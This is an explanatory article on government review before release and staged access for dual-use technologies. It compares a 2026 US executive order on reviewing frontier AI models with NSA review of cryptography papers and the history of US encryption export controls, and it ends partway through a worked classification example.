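# Government review before release and staged access for dual-use technologies

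## What review before release is, and the choices it involves

Governments sometimes examine a technology before its makers release it. They do this with medicines and radio equipment, and they have done it with encryption software and scientific papers. In June 2026, the United States asked to do it with the strongest AI models in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under a voluntary scheme, AI developers would give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to selected outside organisations. A model is covered if its cyber capabilities (roughly, its skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems) pass a classified threshold.

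A 30-day review raises the questions of whether 30 days is long enough to find anything out and, if it isn't, whether the developer has to keep waiting. Officials in older regimes have faced both questions for decades and answered them in quite different ways. Their record is the best guide to what such a period can achieve.

### The basic terms

A dual-use technology has ordinary civilian uses and can also be used for weapons, espionage or attack. The US Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, it defines a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* summarises the European Union's definition, which explicitly covers software and technology as well as goods.

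Bromley and Brockmann (2021), in *Implementing the 2021 Recast of the EU Dual-Use Regulation*, mention that European dual-use controls cover even the software in self-driving cars and the chemicals in toothpaste. Much of what reviewers see is therefore harmless, and much of the difficulty in designing a review is in clearing harmless items quickly.

AI models fit the definition. A model that finds a security flaw in a bank's software can help the bank fix it or help a thief exploit it. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) compares such models to sensors, lasers and avionics, which the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export-control agreement, already covers.

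In pre-release review, a government body examines a product, paper or model before it reaches its users. For example, the FCC, the American communications regulator, requires radio devices to be authorised before anyone markets them in the United States or imports them, in order to prevent harmful interference, according to its *Approval Guide*. *A Primer on FCC Radio Frequency Device Equipment Authorization Rules*, by the law firm Pillsbury, lists Wi-Fi routers and garage door openers among the devices that emit radio signals on purpose.

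Staged access is release to successively larger groups, with conditions at each stage. Developers often release phone and computer apps this way. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* explains how a developer can spread an update over seven days. The update goes to a growing percentage of users, and the developer can pause it if something breaks, as AppleInsider reported in *Apple now lets mac app developers release updates in phases*. Under Apple's rules, if the developer removes the app from sale partway through and later restores it, that version goes to all users at once. For AI developers, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access, and suggests that different levels of risk may call for different options. The last stage, if there is one, is general release, when the public or any paying customer can have the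 product.

A trusted partner is an organisation that gets access before general release because of who it is or what it does. A newspaper that receives a novel weeks before it goes on sale, so that its critic can review it, is a trusted partner of the publisher. With AI models, the reason for early access is usually defence. A power company that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws before attackers get the model has more time to fix them.

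### What every regime has to settle

The regimes differ in subject matter, legal basis and age, but their designers all had to either answer much the same questions or leave officials to improvise.

1. What triggers review? The trigger can be a published number, an official's judgement, or the producer's own reading of published criteria. Self-classification is the name for that last arrangement: the producer applies the criteria, reports the result and does not wait for a decision. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules long used published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while the government's methods of assessment stayed secret. For AI the usual candidate is the amount of computation used in training: 10²⁶ operations in an earlier federal rule, 10²⁵ in the EU's AI Act. A developer knows that number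 before training starts. A developer can also stay just under it, or make a model more capable afterwards with cheap additional training. A classified test of capability is harder to game and harder to plan for.

2. When does the clock start? It could start when the producer sends something in, or only when the reviewer accepts the submission as complete. During the EU's revision of its export rules, the European Parliament wanted national authorities to decide on licence applications within 30 days of "valid submission", as Bromley and Brockmann recount. A lot hangs on "valid". Whoever decides that an application is complete can delay the start without ever missing a deadline.

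3. How long does the review window last? The window is fixed if its length is set in advance for every case. Even then a reviewer may have the power to stop the clock, that is, to suspend or restart the window, usually because some piece of information is missing. The Parliament's 30 days never became law. The member states considered a common limit unworkable, since their practices and resources differed too much. The American 30 days also came out of bargaining: according to press coverage that Just Security cites in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, the original plan was for 90, and the cut did much to calm the industry.

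4. What is the default at expiry? If the window ends without a decision, either the producer may release or the waiting continues. This choice settles who pays for a slow reviewer. Where release is the default, an understaffed agency lets things through unexamined. Where waiting is the default, the producer bears the delay and the agency has little reason to hurry. De Mooy argues for release, with the government obliged to invoke a defined legal power if it wants to hold a model longer. The executive order has no rule on the point.

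5. Can the reviewer block, or only advise? Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators of AI models today "can look and warn, but not stop". They reserve the word "control" for an arrangement in which identifiable people can prevent or interrupt the action while that would still change the outcome. There is a good deal of room between a veto and a letter of concern. De Mooy's list of permissible outcomes includes release with conditions, limited deployment, and a delay of bounded length while more evidence comes in.

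6. Who gets early access, and who chooses them? Early access is worth money as well as security. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with access to restricted American models in the summer of 2026 and no published criteria for joining them. Just Security quotes a law firm that was already urging companies to position themselves for "trusted-partner designation".

7. What happens to later versions? A regime can demand a fresh review for every change, ignore changes altogether, or accept a pre-agreed change plan: a plan approved once that lists the later changes a producer may make without a new review. For a bridge or a pesticide this might be a footnote. For software it may be the most important item here, because the reviewed version can be out of date within weeks. The executive order has no provision for updates to a model that officials have already examined.

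The public still lacks most of the answers for the American AI scheme. The White House finalised its framework in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

### Voluntary, mandatory, and costly to refuse

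Review is mandatory when the law forbids release without it. For example, an importer who skips the FCC's procedure for a router breaks the rules. Drug approval is also mandatory, so it is a poor precedent for the claim that companies will submit to review voluntarily. But it is a very good source on deadlines, staged access and changes to products already on sale, which drug regulators have dealt with for decades.

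In a voluntary scheme, the producer may decline review and release anyway. The executive order's scheme is voluntary on its face, since the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security doubts that the president had much choice, because a compulsory scheme would have needed a statute and the order invokes none. The drawback of a voluntary scheme is incomplete coverage. The Congressional Research Service notes that a major developer that stays out leaves a gap, which officials cannot close under the order.

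Some review falls between these because it is voluntary in law but de facto mandatory, as refusing has consequences. TechTarget notes that companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts may not feel free to refuse such a large customer. The Next Web attributes the pressure to reputation and politics, since a company that refuses invites regulation. That works only if the threat of regulation is credible, and according to the same article, it probably isn't under an administration that prefers light regulation. The government can also apply public pressure, as when the White House called on Meta in June 2026 to submit its models as its competitors had done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*).

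The bluntest way to pressure companies is to use an unrelated legal power. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two models from the AI company Anthropic. Two weeks after that, its competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, concludes from these events that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, and it infers why OpenAI agreed from the order of events. But De Mooy, who supports pre-release review in principle, also thinks the laboratories probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying. Axios reported in *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) that by July both companies' newest models had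 received "nods from the government before wide release".

Another explanation is that large developers like the arrangement. Just Security argues that a leading company benefits from helping to write the rules, choosing partners jointly with officials and gaining some of the state's legitimacy, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. Both explanations could be true of the same company. Participation alone can't distinguish between them, since a developer might hand over its model willingly or out of fear. A refusal, and the government's response to it, would be more informative. Until a developer refuses, a high rate of participation is weak evidence that producers find a review reasonable.

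### Review in parallel and review in sequence

How long a review delays release depends on how much of the producer's other work can happen at the same time. Suppose a developer needs 25 days after training a model to finish its own tests, arrange servers and write the documentation. A 30-day review delays release by 5 days if it runs in parallel with this work, and by the full 30 if it starts only once the work is done. In general, if preparation takes *p* days and review takes *r*, release comes *p* + *r* days after training when they run in sequence. When they run in parallel, release comes after the longer of the two, so a review shorter than the preparation adds no delay.

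The FCC's old ban on marketing radio devices before authorisation drew complaints that it was onerous and stifled innovation. *New FCC Equipment Marketing Rules Allow Pre Sale of Radio Frequency Devices*, an alert on the law firm Wiley's site, describes the relaxed rules. A seller may advertise a device and sign conditional sales contracts during the review, provided that buyers know delivery depends on the outcome. The seller still may not deliver the device until it is authorised.

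The executive order permits something similar for AI. Its window covers up to 30 days before developers "plan to release" a model to trusted partners. The developer picks that release date, and no clause requires the developer to stop work in the meantime. The public gets the model only after the partners do, so Fenwick warns in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait for the open market can exceed 30 days. Just Security adds that the order sets no limit on the partner stage, and that press reports of a 30-day wait before public release misread it.

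During parallel review, the developer is still changing the product, so officials may spend their 30 days on a version that is never released. One remedy is to let them keep examining the product after release. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was to have access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service.

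### Whether anyone can undo the release

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that when a decision is irreversible, meaningful control is possible only beforehand. A review before release therefore matters more when officials or producers can do less afterwards.

A company can switch off a hosted model after release, because users send their requests to the company's computers and never hold the model itself. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after the Commerce Department told it to deny foreign nationals access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company withdrew them from all users, as Harvard Law Review recounts in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The shutdown lasted nineteen days by De Mooy's count, and customers who had built products on the models had no warning. A recall is therefore possible, but it is disruptive and incomplete. An attacker keeps whatever the model has already produced,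 and a rival laboratory may have used distillation, which means putting huge numbers of questions to a model and training another one on the answers.

The release of a medicine is partly reversible. The manufacturer can recall unsold packets and doctors can stop prescribing it, but nobody can take back a dose a patient has swallowed. This is a strong argument for releasing a medicine in stages, because a problem that appears in the first thousand patients can be caught before the next million take it.

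An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. After release, there are copies on computers all over the world, and nobody can shut them all down. This affects several of the choices above. Release by default at the end of a window is a tolerable rule for a hosted service, since officials who discover a danger after release can still ask for a shutdown. If reviewers miss the deadline for an open-weight model, the release can't be undone. De Mooy would have reviewers consider how a model is released for roughly this reason, but the executive order applies the same window to both kinds. A scientific paper is just as hard to recall once it has been published.

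## Voluntary review of cryptography papers by the National Security Agency

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' codes and protects those of the US government. Until the 1970s, few people in the United States outside the agency worked on cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes. Then university researchers began to publish on the subject, and banks and other companies began to want codes for their computers. The NSA worried that a foreign government might learn from a paper how to build a code the agency couldn't break, or might notice that its current code was weak and replace it. After several years of disputes, the agency and the researchers settled on a scheme that let researchers choose whether to show the NSA their papers before publication.

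### How the scheme arose

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several cryptography papers. He warned that the authors and the institute could be prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to a National Academy of Sciences report, recounts that Meyer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The symposium went ahead. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers, so that the universities would stand behind them if the government prosecuted. It didn't, and a Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

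The government had stronger powers over inventions. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency who thinks that disclosing an invention would harm national security can have the Patent Office withhold the patent and forbid the inventor to talk about the invention. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that patent examiners compared each application with lists of sensitive fields supplied by the agencies. In fiscal year 1979 the office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 of them to the agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the 243 applications under these orders, 200 already carried classification markings and 43 did not. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. In 1980 three applications from the 1930s were still under NSA-sponsored secrecy orders. No court had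 ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order in April 1978 for an encryption device. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained the device to anyone but federal agents. The order included no reasons, no end date and no way to appeal. It was also hard to obey, because Davida had to name the people he had sent his technical report to, and his department may already have sent it to anyone who asked. At about the same time, three engineers in Seattle received an order covering a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Newspapers reported both cases, and the government lifted Davida's order in June and the engineers' in October.

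Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, explained the two cases differently. He called Davida's order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material was already public. He said his reviewers had disagreed about the scrambler, and he had chosen to "err on the side of national security". He added that if Davida had published in a journal instead of seeking a patent, the question of a secrecy order would not have arisen. This was a problem for the NSA because it had no statutory power to make independent researchers submit their work before publication, as the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987) confirms.

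### The sixty-day grant condition

The NSA could also comment on cryptography research at the grant stage, because the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, had agreed in 1977 to send the agency cryptography proposals. The NSF official involved had ruled out secret advice of the form "Don't support this but I can't tell you why".

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of the RSA cipher. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security. Inman told the journal *Science*, in an explanation the House committee quotes, that the NSA wanted to fund the research itself. Adleman learned by telephone that the NSF would not pay for parts of his project. He didn't want the NSA's money because he feared that the agency might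 classify his work and cut off his funding if he objected.

The NSF approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any results that might require classification and let the NSF review them before he published. He agreed to hold the paper back during the review, "provided such review and determination are completed within sixty days" of the NSF receiving it.

The review had a fixed window, with release as the default. The window began on receipt, without a prior check for completeness. The trigger for review was less clear, because researchers had to decide which results were "potentially classifiable", and a researcher without a security clearance can't know which of the government's own codes a theorem might endanger. An executive order of April 1982 made grantees in general responsible for the same first judgement.

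The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording because it conflicted with university policy and seemed unnecessary. The university already sent its cryptography results to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The NSF negotiated different terms, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981.

### The study group's procedure

By then the university's practice was close to official advice. At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, had set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, and the NSA's general counsel. The group worked without security clearances, so it could not judge for itself how much secrecy the NSA needed, and it eventually accepted the need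 as a working hypothesis.

The NSA drafted legislation that would have made it a crime to publish on a covered subject without the agency's licence. The group rejected this, partly because it had not been able to assess the danger and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary arrangement. In 1981 it recommended a trial of the following procedure.

1. The NSA consults the technical societies, decides which areas of research it wants to see, and invites authors to send in their manuscripts.
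2. An author who is willing sends the manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
3. The NSA returns it promptly. If it wants changes, deletions or a delay, it explains why "to the extent feasible".
4. An author who disagrees may ask a committee of five to look at the paper. The NSA's director appoints two of the five and the president's science adviser appoints the other three.
5. The author and the journal decide what to do. Neither has any duty to take part in the first place, or to comply.

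The scheme called for review "promptly" but set no fixed number of days. It hardly needed a fixed period, because the NSA reviewed a paper at the same time as the journal did, and the author could publish whether or not the agency had finished. The five-member appeal committee was a real concession because the NSA appointed only a minority of its members, although executive branch officials appointed all five.

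Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. In a minority report, he argued against any restraint. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and he feared that a voluntary scheme would be the first step towards a compulsory one. He also thought the group's report would help the NSA argue that government control was necessary.

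The NSA wasn't satisfied either. It disliked the precedent and saw a danger in simultaneous review, presumably because a journal's editor and referees would already have copies of any alarming paper. It worried most about what it called a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through and do serious damage. The agency thought one would become more likely as more researchers entered the field. Even if almost every author cooperated, voluntary review could not stop a blockbuster from one who didn't.

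### What became of the papers

By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two had implications for national security, and the parties resolved both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The Office of Technology Assessment, drawing on *Science* and the NSA, reports about 200 papers by 1984. The NSA challenged nine, of which the authors modified six and withdrew three.

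The NSA objected to between 4 and 5 percent of papers at both dates. All nine challenges ended in a change or a withdrawal, although no author had to do either. The NSA may have chosen its cases well and explained them persuasively, or authors who relied on federal grants may have been afraid to refuse. The published counts fit both explanations, and since the NSA supplied the figures on challenges, outsiders had little means of checking them.

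In 1989 an NSA spokeswoman said that the agency approved about 93 percent of the papers it received, but she gave no totals. The share it did not approve, about 7 percent, was somewhat higher than before. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) records that the study group had proposed the procedure as a two-year experiment and that it was still in effect in 1996. The council found that the NSA had asked for only a few changes in that time, and it saw no lasting chilling effect on academic research. Davida, however, was still complaining in 1989 that the agency had "bullied the academic community".

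If the scheme faded, it did so by becoming less important, and a dispute in 1989 shows why. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox, had written a paper describing two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre. The government's standard cipher, the Data Encryption Standard, was designed for special hardware and ran slowly as software. Merkle designed his ciphers for ordinary processors, and on a Sun workstation his method could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits per second. Anyone with a computer could have had fast encryption without buying special hardware.

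Xerox showed the paper to government officials when it sought an export licence for a program. In the *New York Times* article *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Markoff (1989) reported that Xerox executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and asked the company not to publish it. The NSA said it had no record of a review. Merkle had meanwhile given copies to several colleagues for comment, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, an independent computer consultant. In July Gilmore posted it on Usenet, a network for exchanging messages and programs, and it reached more than 8,000 sites worldwide.

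In *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, Gilmore (1989) gave his reasons for distributing the paper. He had heard that the NSA, a large customer of one Xerox division, had threatened to take its business elsewhere. A Xerox vice-president said the company had made a business decision and denied that pressure from the NSA had played any part. The export rules exempted published material, and Gilmore argued that he had published the paper by offering it to anyone who sent him $10. He faced no criminal charge, and Xerox did not sue. Gilmore had said that Merkle was not involved, and Merkle told the recipients that he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

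This paper may not have gone through the voluntary scheme, since it reached officials through an export application, so it is weak evidence about how well the scheme worked. But it supports the NSA's concern about papers that circulate during review. One reader with a copy and a network connection could now release a paper even if the author, the employer and the agency all wanted it withheld.

### Had the scheme failed by 1984?

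Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, thought the voluntary approach had already failed, but the evidence is thin. Pierce relies on a line in James Bamford's 1982 book about the NSA, *The Puzzle Palace*, which says researchers had "all but officially ignored" the proposal. The NSA sent the American Mathematical Society its operating procedures only in April 1982, so Bamford was judging a scheme that had barely started.

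The number of submissions is hard to reconcile with a general boycott. Wallerstein puts the whole field at a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. Even if the first 46 submissions took two full years to arrive, they amount to nearly a quarter of the field's output over that period, and about 150 more had arrived by 1984. The comparison is rough because the field was growing and some submissions may have come from outside it.

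Pierce is more convincing in arguing that a voluntary scheme could never guarantee the uniform review the NSA wanted. By that standard, the scheme failed from the start. Counting the papers submitted gives no information about those that researchers did not submit.

Pierce also describes some earlier American experiments with voluntary censorship. During the First World War the government asked reporters to censor themselves, but publications that hadn't joined printed the information anyway. A 1954 Commerce Department programme to keep unclassified strategic data from foreigners was no more successful. But in the Second World War the Office of Censorship issued a narrow code that named the types of military information it wanted withheld, and compliance was generally good. The war no doubt helped, and so, probably, did telling people precisely what not to print, which the NSA found difficult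 to do without revealing secrets.

### Compulsory review as a prior restraint

Pierce expected the NSA to fall back on the arms-export regulations, and argued that this would be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government measure that stops people from publishing rather than punishing them afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to such measures. The regulations covered unclassified technical data that could help someone design a cryptographic device, and counted disclosure to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Read literally, they required a State Department licence for an ordinary journal article on cryptography.

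In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court had set out what a lawful system of advance review requires. The censor may demand to see a film first, but must then promptly either license it or go to court. The government has to prove its case there, and any ban before the court rules must be as short as possible. The export regulations let the State Department refuse a licence without going to court, so an author who wanted to challenge the refusal had to sue.

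Justice Department lawyers had reached much the same conclusion in an internal memorandum in May 1978. A federal appeals court disagreed that year in a case about missile technology. It thought the procedure was adequate because a disappointed applicant could appeal administratively and then go to court. Pierce replies that *Freedman* requires the government to start the court proceedings, which seems right.

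There is also a national security exception, though its scope is uncertain. Pierce argues that it doesn't apply because Congress had never authorised the restraint and had twice rejected similar ones. The first example is a good one, since in 1917 Congress refused to let the president ban publication of defence information in wartime. The second is less similar because the 1957 proposal would have made it a crime to disclose classified information, which the private cryptographers weren't working with.

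Pierce's case is weaker where it assumes that review of papers was compulsory. In February 1980 the State Department had announced that the regulations did not cover basic theoretical research or require prepublication review. It still claimed authority over algorithms with advanced cryptologic uses, and the House committee complained that the announcement clarified little. Uncertainty was therefore probably a greater burden on authors than censorship, and it could be enough to deter them. Before the 1977 symposium, Stanford's lawyers had told a graduate student that the university might not pay for a student's defence as it would for a professor's. The courts took up the constitutional question for encryption software only in the 1990s, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*.

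Pierce's article nonetheless ends by proposing its own compulsory review, on the theory that a short delay harms a cryptography paper less than it harms political speech. Congress would define the covered information precisely. The government would then have to either allow prompt publication or prove in court, by "clear and convincing evidence", that the paper would do serious, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The court might be a special one with expert judges or clerks. After two years the author could make the government prove its case again. The default is release, as in De Mooy's proposal for AI models.

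### Three conditions for voluntary review

Wallerstein left open whether other sciences could copy the study group's procedure, but named three features of cryptography that anyone who tried would have to consider.

The lack of a deadline probably caused so little trouble because the field was small. Most of its few dozen researchers were working colleagues, and there were fewer than 100 papers a year, which an agency of the NSA's size could easily read. With thousands of manuscripts, "promptly" would soon have had to be replaced with a specific time limit.

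The NSA was an expert reviewer because it used cryptography every day and knew which results would interfere with its work. Few government bodies know the research they oversee this well. But such an expert also has its own interests. An agency that reads other people's messages has reason to be wary of strong codes, even where the public would benefit from them. Wallerstein makes the related point that businesses needed good encryption to protect their data from sabotage, so too much secrecy could itself damage national security.

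Finally, the NSA challenged only about one paper in 22, so most authors lost nothing by taking part, and the agency could negotiate over each difficult case. If it had wanted cuts in a third of the papers, authors would presumably have stopped sending them.

The government treated optical engineers more harshly. In August 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a symposium in San Diego, and according to Pierce it did so by threatening to use the arms-export rules. After several such disputes, President Reagan issued a directive, NSDD-189, in 1985. Federally funded basic research was to remain unrestricted as far as possible, and where national security required control, the government was to classify the work. Agencies had to consider whether to classify the work before they awarded the money, when a researcher could still turn it down. But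 as the Office of Technology Assessment points out, the directive left the export-control laws in place, and those laws had caused much of the trouble.

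## Encryption exports, from licences to self-classification

Until the end of 1996, most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, together with tanks and missiles. A company that wanted to sell one abroad had to apply to the State Department for a licence, which officials granted or refused case by case. Today a company can sell an ordinary product that contains encryption in nearly every country without asking for permission first, and at most it sends the government a spreadsheet once a year.

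### From the munitions list to a 30-day review

The U.S. Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed cryptography from the munitions list on 30 December 1996, except for items designed or adapted for military use. The Commerce Department took over the rest the same day. At first, exporters still needed a licence for every country except Canada, under *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued by Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration. Several agencies still judged applications case by case, and the bureau advised exporters to allow 40 days.

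Companies could avoid the licence in two main ways. The first was for products with weak encryption. A mass-market program with 40-bit keys could qualify for a one-time, seven-day review, and if it passed, the company could export it like any other software.

The second way was to help the government read encrypted messages. The Clinton administration wanted companies to build "key recovery" products, which would let officials with legal authority decrypt a user's data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A company that promised to work on these could meanwhile export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery. It had to submit a business plan, and officials renewed its permission every six months if it had met the plan's milestones. They were therefore judging the company's future products as well as the one it wanted to sell. The offer ran until the end of 1998.

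In September 1999 the administration announced a different approach, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could now export encryption products with keys of any length to private customers, usually after a one-time technical review. They could also sell foreign governments "retail" products, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) described as "widely available in the market".

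For the review, the company sent a description of its algorithms and key lengths to the bureau and to an "encryption request coordinator" at Fort Meade in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters. If it heard nothing within 30 days after the bureau received a complete request, it could export to any non-government customer. The bureau wrote that it used the process to classify products "and not to delay or deny a proposed transaction". This was a big change from 1996, when the government was deciding whether to allow the export at all.

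### From review to self-classification

In October 2000 the bureau published a rule in the Federal Register that dropped the 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries and allowed a first, limited form of self-classification.

The larger step came on 25 June 2010, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010), as the export bureau was by then called, replaced the 30-day wait with an electronic registration for products "of lesser national security concern". Once registered, a company could export immediately. It had to report its products once a year but no longer had to file sales reports on them every six months. Most mass-market products got similar treatment, and only "a few categories" still needed a 30-day request.

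On 20 September 2016 the bureau abolished the registration too. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption FAQs* (2017), the same rule extended the licence exception to sales to "less sensitive" government customers worldwide, which had previously required individual licences. This group includes public universities but not government research institutes, even those within a university.

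An amendment of 29 March 2021 removed the annual reporting requirement for most finished mass-market products, so a company selling an ordinary consumer app had almost no paperwork to file.

### *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*

Source code, the text programmers write, had a separate history because it can be both a product and a publication. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence, and officials told him he did because they considered Snuffle a munition.

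Bernstein sued in 1995. The following year a federal district judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, held that source code is speech under the First Amendment, and then that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Commerce took over export controls on encryption within weeks of the second ruling. Bernstein then challenged the new regulations, and Patel ruled against those too in 1997.

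In its 1996 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration wrote that it controlled encryption software for its "functional capacity to encrypt information", regardless of any ideas the software might convey. The bureau exempted printed source code but controlled the same code on a diskette. This distinction was hard to defend, since anyone abroad could buy a book of code and type or scan in the program. The bureau evidently saw the problem, because it reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read.

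In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Like Patel, the panel applied the test from *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case. It found the scheme unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants could not get a refusal reviewed in court, and there was no firm time limit. Agencies had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, but a referred application could wait indefinitely.

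The panel stressed that it was not treating all software as speech. A few months later, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, and Patel dismissed the case in 2003. *Bernstein* therefore left no binding appellate decision on whether the government may require review of source code before publication.

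Under the rules of January 2000, anyone could post publicly available source code on the internet without review. They only had to send the government the web address or a copy by the time of posting, which the Bureau of Export Administration estimated would take five minutes. Posting the code did not count as knowingly exporting it to an embargoed country, even though people there could download it. In October the bureau extended the exemption to free compiled programs. The 2021 amendment ended the notification requirement, except for code with non-standard cryptography.

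The bureau explained the exemption partly by the "open source" approach to software development and did not mention the lawsuit. But it had just lost in two courts and was facing a third hearing, so the case very likely played a part.

### How License Exception ENC works today

Exporters still legally need a licence to send controlled encryption products to any country except Canada, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing policy. In practice, most use License Exception ENC, a standing permission that replaces the individual licence if they meet its conditions. The conditions are in the bureau's *§ 740.17 Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, which it last amended in April 2024. The May 2026 version of the bureau's *Part 748* still directs exporters to the same paragraphs.

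1. Check the customer. The exception does not cover a short list of embargoed countries and state sponsors of terrorism. At the other extreme, an American company can supply its own foreign subsidiaries without filing anything. It can do the same for a private company that is based in one of about three dozen favoured countries, mostly US allies, and will use the product to develop new products of its own.
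2. Compare the product with two published lists, in paragraphs (b)(2) and (b)(3). They cover such things as high-capacity network equipment, chips, programming toolkits and tools for breaking codes.
3. If the product is on neither list, classify it and export it immediately. If it needs an annual report, send that by 1 February of the following year.
4. If the product is on either list, file a classification request with answers to a technical questionnaire. Some customers can then have the product at once, while others have to wait 30 days or need a licence.

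| Product | Favoured countries | Private customers elsewhere | Government customers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| On neither list | At once, without a request | At once, without a request | At once, without a request |
| Chips and toolkits not for the mass market, non-standard cryptography, network forensics | At once after filing | After 30 days | After 30 days |
| High-capacity network equipment | At once after filing | After 30 days | After 30 days if "less sensitive"; otherwise licence |
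| Quantum cryptography, network penetration tools, customised products | At once after filing | After 30 days | Licence |
| Source code that is not public | At once after filing | At once after filing | Licence |
| Code-breaking tools | At once after filing for private customers; licence for governments | After 30 days | Licence |
| Products that let customers insert their own cryptography | At once after filing | Licence | Licence |

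An exporter also may not use the exception for the intrusion and code-breaking tools if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without the system owner's permission.

The 30 days begin when the bureau's electronic system registers a complete request. When they end, the company may export unless the bureau has told it that the exception doesn't cover its product. Release was also the default in 2000.

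Officials may, however, put a request on "hold without action" to get more information "or for any other reason necessary to ensure an accurate classification". Days on hold don't count towards the 30. Because that reason is so broad and the regulation sets no maximum for a hold, officials can extend the wait for as long as they want.

Permission gained through the bureau's silence is also provisional. The bureau may ask for more technical information before or after the 30 days are up. The company then has 14 days to answer and can ask for up to 14 more. If the company doesn't answer, the bureau may suspend or revoke its right to use the exception for that product.

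The same regulations set a stricter review deadline for food exports than for encryption. Under License Exception AGR, which covers farm products going to Cuba, agencies have 11 business days to object, with "no provisions for stopping the processing time". The exporter still has to check the government's system before shipping. The agencies can work to a fixed deadline because an objection is easy to make. Any one of them can send the shipment into ordinary licensing by objecting in writing that it raises proliferation concerns or may promote terrorism. Encryption reviewers face a more technical question.

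### Self-classification in practice

Companies do most of the work under self-classification. A producer decides which paragraph of the export rules describes its product, and resellers may rely on that decision. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a developer who builds someone else's encryption library into a product has to classify the finished product separately instead of using the library's classification. A company that is unsure can ask the bureau for a formal classification.

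A company lists each product in its annual report only once. If it has no new products that year, it sends an email saying that nothing has changed. The report for a product first exported on 2 January is due on 1 February of the next year, nearly 13 months later. If the company has misclassified the product, foreign customers may have been using it all that time. This delay is tolerable for a product that officials would have cleared anyway, but much less so for one whose release could do irreversible harm.

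### A worked example

Suppose a company makes a gateway for virtual private networks, which businesses use to connect their offices securely over the internet. The gateway encrypts traffic at 1,000 megabits per second with a standard algorithm and a 128-bit key. The rules class a gateway as high-capacity network equipment if it handles at least 250 megabits per second with keys longer than 80 bits, so the company has to file a classification request.

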